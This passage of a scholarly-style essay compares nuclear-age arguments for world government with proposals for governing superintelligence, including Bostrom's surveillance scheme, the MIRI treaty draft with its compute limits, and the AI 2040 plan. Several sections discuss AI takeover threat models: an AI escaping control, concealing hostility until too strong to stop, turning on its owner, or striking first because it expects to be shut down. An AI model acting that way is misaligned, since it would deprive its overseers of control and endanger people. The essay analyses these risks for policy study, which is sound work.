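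To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the tags cost about 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways someone could use such a system.

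Policing alone would not stop states from attacking one another, and might make them more dangerous. So Bostrom also wants a global institution that can prevent wars between great powers and suppress arms races even when governments have strong reasons to defect. In the first-strike case, it could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, perhaps keeping some weapons itself in case anyone cheated. A danger from individuals could require both policing and the global institution, since one state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone.

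Bostrom thinks both should exist before anyone draws the black ball. International agreements can take decades, but there might be only a few days' warning if a blogger explains how to turn a published experiment into a weapon. He cites the Cold War as evidence that danger alone does not produce agreement. Everybody accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That success is weak evidence about weapons, however, because no state's security depended on those chemicals.

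### Where loss of control belongs

Bostrom discusses superintelligence only briefly in the 2019 paper. In a note, he groups a race to build it with the first-strike problem, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The leader therefore has an incentive to put everyone at risk of a disaster that nobody wants.

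He reaches this classification through a variation on Teller's worry. Suppose the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. Its leaders would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not. If the atmosphere had then ignited, rivalry would have been the cause, because without it they would have held back. Bostrom attributes a disaster to a hidden danger only if the people involved would have gone ahead even when fully coordinated.

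This test is useful for AI because people could lose control of AI in either way. If developers release a system they know to be risky because they fear a competitor, a binding agreement could stop them. If every expert wrongly believes that the system is safe, a world government would probably build it too. It might spend longer on safety testing because it would have no rival to beat, but it would also have nobody outside it to object. Bostrom concedes that leaders with extensive surveillance powers could be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

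Cheaper training could eventually let small groups build a dangerous AI. That looks like Bostrom's glass-and-battery case but would be worse in one respect. His small groups have to want destruction, which few people do, whereas anyone ambitious and careless could lose control of an AI. The number of people who might cause a catastrophe would then be much larger than 8,000, though they would also be easier to deter or persuade than fanatics.

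Other parts of the scheme fit an escaped AI badly. A ball from the urn is something that people use, and the third feature of the default condition describes the motives of the people who might use it. An AI that has escaped control is a new actor whose motives need not be recognisably human. If it took over the world, it could also end the semi-anarchic condition on its own by policing everyone, overruling every state and depriving anyone with rival motives of power. All three features of the dangerous condition would be gone, but humanity would have lost everything. Leaving that condition therefore protects humanity only if it happens under human control.

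The Panopticon is also a poor defence against an AI. Bostrom argues that it would also give the authorities control over computers, because they could watch what people type and what is on their screens. But an AI system running on servers needs neither a keyboard nor a screen. The surveillance would still reveal people building a forbidden system, but so might inspections of large data centres, which would intrude on far fewer people. The tags also depend on AI to interpret their recordings, so the authorities would have to trust some AI systems to guard against others.

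### Compared with Morgenthau and Herz

Bostrom agrees with the realists that states with no authority above them cannot reliably restrain a dangerous technology. But he distinguishes his semi-anarchic condition from international anarchy because it comes in degrees and exists within states as well as between them. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder. People tolerate this because one murderer can do only limited harm, but they could not if a murderer could destroy a city.

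Bostrom's thought experiment extends Herz's argument. Herz thought missiles had made the state's frontier useless as a shell against foreign enemies. In the glass-and-battery world, the enemy may be a citizen already inside the frontier, so merging all states into one would not help. Morgenthau's world state would hold a monopoly of the most destructive weapons, but it could not keep that monopoly if anybody could make such weapons at home. Bostrom argues that preventing such attacks would require more effective preventive policing than any state has ever had.

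Bostrom's proposal would also require far more surveillance than the inspections proposed in 1946. Those inspectors would have looked for uranium mines and large plants, while Bostrom's officers would have to watch everyone all the time, because the dangerous materials might be in every kitchen. An AI system that needs a huge data centre is more like a uranium plant, so for now the surveillance it would require is closer to Morgenthau's than to Bostrom's.

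Bostrom is less demanding than Morgenthau about the form the authority takes. It need not be a state, and it need only deal with the gravest dangers. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he writes, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. China and Russia would see this as the American order that Craig expects them to reject. Bostrom is describing what would work, whether or not countries would accept it, but a country that expected to live under such an order might start a war to prevent it.

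Bostrom also says little about the world community that Morgenthau and Niebuhr thought had to exist first. His restriction to acts that nearly everybody abhors partly answers them, because people with different loyalties can still agree that nobody should blow up a city. But they would also have to agree on the enforcement, and many who abhor mass murder would refuse to wear a camera. Very effective surveillance might make their consent unnecessary. Morgenthau thought a world government without popular support would face civil war. A government that could detect every conspiracy as it formed might avoid one, but it would be the tyranny the realists feared.

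Bostrom could have found much of this in the realists, but neither paper cites Morgenthau, Herz, Niebuhr or Russell. The 2005 paper mostly cites work on nanotechnology, space colonisation and the long-run development of society. The 2019 paper draws on nuclear history, including work by the strategist Thomas Schelling and a book in which Waltz debates the spread of nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites Waltz for the view that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. He mentions the Baruch Plan once, to say that most Manhattan Project scientists favoured proposals like it but had little influence by then. In general, he uses the nuclear age as evidence about luck and failed cooperation, and does not discuss its political theory.

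Others have also linked Bostrom's ideas to nuclear-age arguments for world government. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords, in which he said that making war rare was not enough and that great wars had to be abolished. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Russell later argued that science would bring vast upheavals unless the world met four conditions: a world government with all the military force, enough economic equality to end envy, low birth rates, and scope for personal initiative. Unlike Bostrom, Russell evidently hoped to make people less inclined to fight as well as less able to. Lewis-Jones traces the idea of existential security to Einstein and Oppenheimer, and through Craig's work to Niebuhr and Morgenthau.

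Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to the first-strike problem "becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid the attack. Morgenthau would have agreed, but asked how two rivals who fear each other could set up such an authority. Bostrom acknowledges great difficulties in creating one but says little about them.

### Reservations and critics

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for his remedies, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers no judgement on the balance. Despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a majority could use it to force its views on everyone. If a world government fell to a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the surveillance system, much as Deudney would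 require several officials to approve a nuclear launch. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

Readers have often thought Bostrom was recommending the Panopticon. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his argument counts liberty's link to technological progress against liberty, because free societies invent more and so draw more balls from the urn. The essay quotes him as saying that it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens. Bostrom's sentence is about a germ that one person could use to kill billions, and the quotation omits his allowance for "whatever other mechanisms are necessary to prevent malicious use". Its author conceded in a comment that Bostrom argues only *pro tanto*, but still denied that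 mass surveillance would be necessary even in that case.

Adequate defence against some germs is plausible. Bostrom himself recommends better air filters and outbreak monitoring, and if these worked well enough, one malicious person could no longer kill billions. He would reply, correctly, that the world would then not be vulnerable in his sense. But this means the case for surveillance depends on defence being impossible or arriving too late, which his examples assume but don't establish.

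*Democratising Risk* criticises the whole field of existential risk studies for its "response risk", the chance that it recommends measures that do more harm than good. Its remedies include more varied assumptions and more democratic judgement about risk. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes this worry more serious. Humanity could probably recover from losing 15 per cent of its population, but it might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of devastation from 30 to 10 per cent but had a 5 per cent chance of becoming such a tyranny. Anyone who thinks the tyranny would be more than four times as bad as the devastation should reject the authority. Far fewer people would reject it if the danger were extinction. These figures are invented, and the real chance of tyranny is disputed, but the argument for an irreversible remedy is much stronger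 when the disaster is also irreversible.

### Ord's narrower authority

Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, wants strong international institutions but not a world government. *Existential Risk to the Future of Humanity*, a hostile review of his book *The Precipice*, reports that he calls world government "a slippery idea" that could open the way to tyranny, and that he supports only a greater international authority to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons. The reviewer complains that this is not nearly revolutionary enough. On Deudney's scale, Ord's proposal would be reform unless the authority could force a great power to disarm.

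In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for a United Nations report, Ord (2022) argues that humanity must first reduce the present risk of catastrophe and then keep it low permanently, because each dangerous year permanently lowers its chance of survival. An institution for this purpose would need excellent forecasters and the trust of many nations, and Ord suggests the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model for both. The institution would also need a strong ability to coordinate states, which would have to give up some sovereignty. He compares founding it to writing a constitution for humanity.

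It is hard to say how far Ord's institution falls short of world government. The climate panel assesses evidence but cannot compel states, while a constitution normally creates powers that bind those who live under it. If Ord's institution could overrule states on existential risks, it would be a supranational authority with a narrow field, like the one proposed in 1946, and would have the same trouble making a great power comply. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a blog post that reprints the essay, objects that Ord relies too much on global institutions and that the trust they need has to grow from local communities. Niebuhr made a similar point about world government.

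Ord admits that governments would not agree to such an institution now. He hopes that a crisis will change their minds, as the Second World War led to the United Nations, a precedent Bostrom also mentions. Ord also holds that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so the crisis would have to frighten states into giving up sovereignty without destroying them. An AI system that escaped control and was then stopped might be such a crisis, unless governments concluded from their success that they could stop the next one too.

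## How far other international relations work on superintelligence goes

Bostrom and Ord made little use of the theories that international relations scholars had developed in response to nuclear weapons. Other writers have used those theories, or the history of arms control, to ask what superintelligence should mean for world order. Their answers range from a worldwide system of government to an exchange of safety research between rivals.

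### A system that theorists expect to emerge

The most ambitious work is *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), which argues that if humanity survives long enough, it will probably come under a world system of governance, and that the risk of extinction will then fall. Jebari and Adler define such a system as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Wendt's world state would qualify, but so would a voluntary union of sovereign countries.

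They offer this forecast to fill a gap in the philosophy of existential risk. Many philosophers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a few centuries of unusually high extinction risk, after which it will drop permanently to a very low level. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts this, has complained that hardly anyone explains why the risk should drop.

A world system would have to reduce existential risk enormously to give humanity a long future. Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that chance never changed, it would add up to 84 per cent over a thousand years, and humanity could expect to last about 500 more years on average. If the risk fell to one in a thousand per century after the first two centuries, the average would be about 70,000 years. If it only halved at that point, the average would be about 900 years. Jebari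 and Adler admit that the size of the reduction is hard to predict, and they claim only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable.

They derive the system from three schools of thought, including realism and constructivism. They take from realism the argument that nuclear weapons give states a reason to accept a common power or a union like Deudney's. They take Wendt's idea of a struggle for recognition from constructivism, which explains politics by shared ideas such as honour.

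Liberals make arguments that were mostly missing from the nuclear debate. Countries that trade lose more by going to war, and traders need institutions to settle their disputes. Robert Keohane argued that such institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states keep using them even without a dominant power to enforce the rules. Francis Fukuyama expected liberal democracy to spread everywhere, and democracies rarely fight one another. Liberals therefore expect a union of closely connected states, something like the European Union, rather than a world state.

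The system would make extinction less likely by preventing the great-power wars in which states might use most of their nuclear weapons. It would also end the rivalry that makes states careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler think AI is dangerous for similar reasons, because rivalry drives an arms race and mistrust keeps global regulation weak.

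Thorstad thought world unity would not help enough. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have roughly twenty times as much reason to protect humanity as the American government has. He did not think this would turn a high risk into a tiny one. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from ending the rivalry, regardless of how much the rulers cared about humanity. This is a good reply for AI, because two governments that cared deeply about humanity could still race if neither trusted the other.

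Jebari and Adler's forecast of a world system is less convincing. Realists, constructivists and liberals disagree about what drives world politics, so their predictions can't simply be combined. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks that no state can dominate the whole world, because oceans limit its armies, and that international institutions mostly serve the powerful. Jebari and Adler answer the first point by citing drones, space-based weapons and cyber warfare, but they leave liberals to answer the second. They also count Deudney among the theorists who predict a world system, although he thinks that states may fail to build one. As evidence that the system could arrive within a few centuries, they note that trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, but almost all of that growth came before the 2008 financial crisis.

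The timing is a bigger problem for AI. If superintelligence arrives within decades and the world system within centuries, the system would come too late to help people survive the race and would protect only those who already had.

### Bess's timetable

Bess (2022), a historian at Vanderbilt University, would rather people built such a system on purpose. *Planet in Peril* identifies four dangers that he thinks need planet-level solutions: climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics (natural or engineered) and AI. Engineers cannot guarantee that the technologies behind these dangers will work as intended, and governments and companies compete to have them. He expects advanced AI to be especially hard to control because it will behave like an agent. People have become good at managing animals and objects, but other people still deceive and outsmart them, and a capable machine might do the same.

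Bess argues for his remedy by looking at three earlier efforts: the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the 1972 convention against biological weapons and Ronald Reagan's 1983 proposal for a missile shield. He thinks all three fell short mainly because each country still had to look after its own security, so he concludes that technical safeguards will keep failing until the political system changes as well.

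He proposes a federal world government, built in stages out of the United Nations and mature by about 2150. National governments would still run most affairs. The United Nations would handle military security, climate change and dangerous technologies. It would have weighted voting, a Security Council that better reflects economic and military power, and forces able to deal with states that cheat. He wants dictatorships and democracies to be able to work together in it, which Craig also requires of his world state.

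Bess defends this plan by pointing out that change which looks impossible can happen gradually. Western Europe was recovering from a catastrophic war in 1950, and about four decades later its governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which bound them into a partly supranational union. He also denies that people have to build whatever is technically possible. Engineers know how to make supersonic airliners, but airlines went back to slower planes because the fast ones cost too much. This example is less encouraging than he suggests, because no airline feared that a rival with supersonic planes would dominate the world, whereas some governments fear that a rival could do so with AI.

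Bess argues that countries would benefit from each step before the whole system is in place. This is partly true of AI, but in the earlier example of ten actors with a yearly risk of 1 per cent each, making five perfectly safe removes less than a third of the danger over twenty years. He also expects partial failures, including AI disasters, to push governments towards reform, as the world wars did. A disaster that people managed to contain could have that effect.

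Bess wrote in 2022 that AI posed no existential danger yet, and that the problem of control would become far more daunting in three to five decades. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If that forecast is right, only Bess's interim measures, which include safety research and treaties on destabilising weapons, could be in place in time. Over the next ten years, someone who accepts his case for world government would therefore support much the same policies as someone who rejects it.

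### A peace treaty that would also cover machines

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, propose that states remain but give up war. They distinguish two dangers. A state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or the superintelligence might fight for domination for itself. The first could lead to the second, because a system that had learned to conquer for its owner could turn on its owner.

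Carayannis and Draper argue that states preparing for war could produce a superintelligence prepared for war. States already use AI in weapons and military planning, and the first superintelligence may be built by a military project or come under military control. They also draw on Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's argument that any AI with global aims, whatever they were, would also aim to defeat its possible rivals. A superintelligence built into a national defence system would already have the means to do so. If states were permanently at peace, they would have less reason to build such a system.

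Countries now rarely declare war, and the treaty would make that official. Its supporters would also try to end existing conflicts, including civil wars and cold wars. The treaty would aim to prevent attacks on a non-hostile superintelligence and to keep a superintelligence from making war. The writers see this partly as a way for each side to reassure the other that it means no harm and to learn what the other intends.

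An earlier version by one of the two writers, Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020), connects the treaty directly with the nuclear age. Draper called the Baruch Plan a lost opportunity for perpetual peace and hoped that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035, would provide another. In December 2022 an American laser experiment produced more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the fuel, but governments did not start negotiating a peace treaty. This is not surprising, because governments considered international control of the bomb out of fear, and the prospect of cheap energy is not frightening.

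The treaty seems to add little. The United Nations Charter already bars members from threatening or using force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Carayannis and Draper would keep relying on the Charter for enforcement, so a government that ignores the Charter now could ignore the treaty too. They expect politicians to override researchers and impose their own values on a national superintelligence. If they are right, the same politicians would probably decide what the treaty required of the superintelligence. Draper also concedes that the treaty could not deal with non-state actors, a serious limit because companies build most of the leading systems.

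The treaty would help most if a new superintelligence would attack mainly out of fear of being attacked. But governments that promised not to attack a harmless system would have to know whether it was harmless, and a hostile system would have good reason to look harmless until it was too strong to stop.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues call for the least change to world order, although they describe the danger at least as starkly as the others. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of what they built. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

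International relations scholars know the first two dangers from earlier arms races, but AI makes the danger of war harder to judge. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A government might also believe it had to act at once because a rival's AI was about to improve very quickly. China and the United States already have a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would make that dispute more dangerous.

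Morgenthau and Craig wanted hierarchy, meaning an authority above states, because anarchy could lead to extinction. Rendall and colleagues fear most that people will lose control of a superintelligence and it will become that authority. They call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". They also describe a security dilemma like Herz's, but between people and an AI instead of between states. Before the AI became superintelligent, people might fear that it would overpower them, and it might expect them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

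Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence, because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety and then build an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States succeeded, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

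They doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first, because it does not publicly talk or behave as if it were. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the claim that China is racing has been promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports to China several times, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. If they are right, the most urgent task is to avoid provoking a race, which requires no new authority. But intentions can change quickly, and China's government would have good reason to hide a superintelligence programme.

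### Accepting the danger but not the old conclusion

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States do more safety research, share the results and bring Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety. They mention proposals for an international agency, and for a monopoly on advanced AI modelled on the 1946 plan, but do not adopt them, giving feasibility as their main reason. They say such proposals face some of the same obstacles as the international control of atomic energy, and that joint safety research might succeed even if everything more ambitious failed.

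One of those obstacles is verification. Governments would need to know that nobody was cheating, but they might refuse the monitoring this would take. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more hopeful about the near term. Much as Sastry and colleagues do, he argues in Perry World House's *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster* that inspectors could track most of the world's advanced computing power. The two views are compatible if inspection works for a while and then gets harder.

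A world authority may be necessary even if the doubts about verification are right. If anybody could build superintelligence on ordinary computers, Bostrom would see a stronger case for global policing, and voluntary cooperation wouldn't stop people who didn't care about safety. So one could consistently accept everything Rendall and colleagues say about feasibility and still think, as Morgenthau did about the bomb, that the world needs an authority it cannot get.

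They are more optimistic than Morgenthau because they think rivals share an interest in each other's safety. No state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence, so anyone who learns how to give an AI the right goals has a reason to tell everybody. They give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

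The precedent covers only safety measures that cost little. A lock did not make the Soviet arsenal any less able to deter an attack, but Rendall and colleagues themselves write that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI. Suppose that a slower, safer method lowers the chance of losing control by Δ*r* and the chance of winning the race by Δ*w*. Let *C* be how bad a government thinks losing control would be, and *W* how much it values winning over losing. It will use the safer method, roughly, only if

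Δ*r* × *C* > Δ*w* × *W*.

If the method cuts the risk of losing control by 5 percentage points and the chance of winning the race by 30, the government should choose it only if it thinks losing control is more than six times as bad as losing the race. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

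Sharing research helps by making safety less of a disadvantage, which reduces Δ*w*. If sharing reduced Δ*w* almost to nothing, as it might, their modest remedy would be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to change the incentives. An authority above states could force everyone to use the safer method, so that nobody lost ground by using it. Rivals might also agree to share the benefits of superintelligence, which would lower *W* without a world state, though each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement after winning.

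Rendall has also studied why governments did not treat the bomb as a danger to everyone. Scholars call it securitisation when leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival and justifies exceptional measures, and macrosecuritisation when the threatened group is as large as humanity. Rendall's 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* draws lessons from the history of the bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite the article when they argue that decades without nuclear war have made people complacent. They say states and societies behave as if deterrence will work forever.

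They expect something similar could happen with AI. If the first AGI systems seem to do what people want, governments and companies may conclude that the problem is solved, even though more capable systems could still fail. Success would weaken political support for safety measures, much as the absence of nuclear war weakened support for disarmament. In 2023, leading AI researchers tried to present AI as a danger to everyone by signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. President Trump has since described AI as a contest with China that the United States is winning.

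This history makes it easier to understand why Rendall and colleagues ask for so little. A world authority would require governments to put humanity's survival ahead of national advantage, and they failed to do that even after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. But the history also counts against the modest remedy. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, and they don't explain why states that cannot manage nuclear weapons forever would manage superintelligence without a world authority. Perhaps they expect the danger from AI to be temporary, so that voluntary cooperation would have to work only for years or decades.

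### What nuclear specialists have written about AI

Few of the scholars who revived nuclear-age arguments for world order are cited in this literature for work on AI. Deudney is one, as Rendall and colleagues quote his essay with Singh, which claims that a superintelligence would have powers that people used to ascribe to gods. Their long notes cite nothing by Craig or Wendt, nor by William Scheuerman, Rens van Munster or Casper Sylvest, who have all written about nuclear-age realists. Jebari and Adler rely on Wendt's theory but cite only his 2003 article, which is not about AI. These are just two reference lists, and any of the five may have written on AI elsewhere.

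James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist and prominent scholar of war, is sceptical of much of the debate about AI. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, which appeared in the same 2025 collection as Brundage's chapter, he asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is, by hypothesis, something people cannot yet conceive of. He thinks that saying it vastly exceeds human abilities is more of a placeholder than a definition.

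Fearon compares arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For every defence somebody proposes, somebody else can imagine a superintelligence that defeats it. If a country disconnects its nuclear command systems from outside networks, for example, somebody can suppose that the superintelligence brainwashes the officers. Fearon points out that if a superintelligence could do anything physically possible, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

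He means this as a warning against a way of arguing, but it also shows how much the case for drastic remedies depends on what people assume a superintelligence could do. He therefore prefers to ask what it could not do. It could not predict a coin toss in a private room or reliably forecast a war years ahead, and its designs for new weapons would still have to go through factories and military bureaucracies.

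Fearon argues from these limits that mutual nuclear vulnerability will survive AGI. To escape it, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and an enemy facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in by other means. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that the first country to build AGI could not simply conquer other nuclear powers, so governments have less reason to race or to attack a rival's programme.

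If he is right, countries have much less motive for the race that Rendall and colleagues fear, and a country with AGI would find it harder to impose a world government on China, Russia or the United States. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. He thinks the great powers might cooperate to prevent this, as the superpowers did against the spread of nuclear weapons, but he expects monitoring to be very difficult because so much of the same research has beneficial uses.

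Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The objection is correct, but it is only a partial answer to Fearon, who says he has no considered views about AI systems that act on their own. His deterrence argument concerns what one government could do to another. It gives no reason to think that people would keep control of a superintelligence, since an escaped AI might have no cities to lose and no territory it needed to invade.

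Fearon's doubts about definition still matter for loss of control, because they apply to remedies as well as threats. Without knowing what a superintelligence could do, nobody can be very confident that inspections, a peace treaty or a world government would contain it. Rendall and colleagues could reply that this is a reason not to build one yet, but governments would then have to agree on where to stop before anyone knew exactly what they were restraining.

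## Plans to stop a race to superintelligence by treaty, monopoly or deterrence

Several groups have written plans for stopping a race to superintelligence. Some want states to agree not to build it, some want a single international body to do all the dangerous research, and some rely on rivals to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. These plans would give some states, and sometimes new institutions, a great deal of power over others, though none of the writers sets out to found a world government.

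### A treaty run by two powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to AI progress until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher concludes that the treaty must cover the whole world, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

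This standard is stricter than the one for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs anyway. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many. They also doubt that a few cautious states could protect everyone by stopping. If the United States stopped alone, they expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

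The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would already cover training runs like that one. People could keep using models trained before the agreement but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The draft would treat anyone who breaks these limits without permission as trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent. Oppenheimer's group saw the same advantage in banning national uranium mines.

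The limits on training could not be enforced without control of the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters on their territory. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster just under the limit could hardly complete a forbidden training run.

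Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real trouble below 100. The limit of 16 is well below what satellites and spies can reliably find, so governments would need sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it. Monitoring the chips would be easier once inspectors knew where they were. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They would also have to check what the chips were doing. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training but still allow finished models to run by requiring slow cables.

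### Who could overrule whom

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body, and it could act only if both members agreed. Either member could veto any decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

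The United States and China, which would run the coalition, would therefore submit to very little authority above themselves, but the coalition would be a supranational authority over every other member in this one field. A medium-sized training run in France or India would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues say openly that the arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and they would allow the Council to grow. They also say that it centralises only the few functions that have to be central. The Council's field is indeed narrow, but that does not reduce its power within it.

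The two vetoes avoid Baruch's 1946 quarrel with the Soviet Union, since neither the United States nor China could be outvoted. But either could veto action against itself, so if one cheated, the other would have to respond on its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose preamble is almost identical to that of the November 2025 draft. The earlier version relied on a highly centralised international authority to do most of the checking, while the November 2025 draft leaves most of it to American and Chinese intelligence agencies. Washington and Beijing would probably find the later arrangement easier to accept, though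 smaller countries might not.

The treaty's members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that refused to join. If one of those countries tried to build a superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and write that others must treat it accordingly. A state hardly consents to a rule if refusing it brings sanctions and perhaps an attack.

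Leaving would be hard because a country that left would face the same restrictions as other non-members. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. Both Council members would have to approve every transfer of chip-making equipment, and the Council could cap the production of AI chips so that no country accumulated enough to race ahead after leaving. Deudney's nuclear confederation also lets its members leave, but it has no central body to penalise those that do.

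The treaty would not nationalise AI companies. They could keep their data centres, although owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. But a company planning a medium-sized training run would have to show the technical body its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. Governments already supervise some private businesses this closely. The United States, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

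### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a shorter halt. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

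The scenario keeps AI progress reversible through what *A Short Summary of AI 2040* calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". According to *5 Plan A Scenarios*, the governments gather computing hardware in particular countries outside the deal, where military forces watch over it. Presumably neither side could then seize the chips and race ahead before the other destroyed them. The 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants among the parties, whereas Plan A would put the hardware where neither party can easily seize it. Plan A's approach seems better suited to AI, because a party that broke the deal could use a data centre at once.

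Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would need declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

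Even 99 per cent might leave out many chips. If the world had computing power equal to 20 million H100s, the missing 1 per cent would be 200,000, or 12,500 times the largest unregistered cluster allowed in the MIRI draft. How much this matters depends on the danger. A government with 200,000 hidden chips could not easily dominate rivals who had a hundred times as many. But it might still build something it could not control, and its rivals' larger stocks would do little to prevent that. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not just their share of the total.

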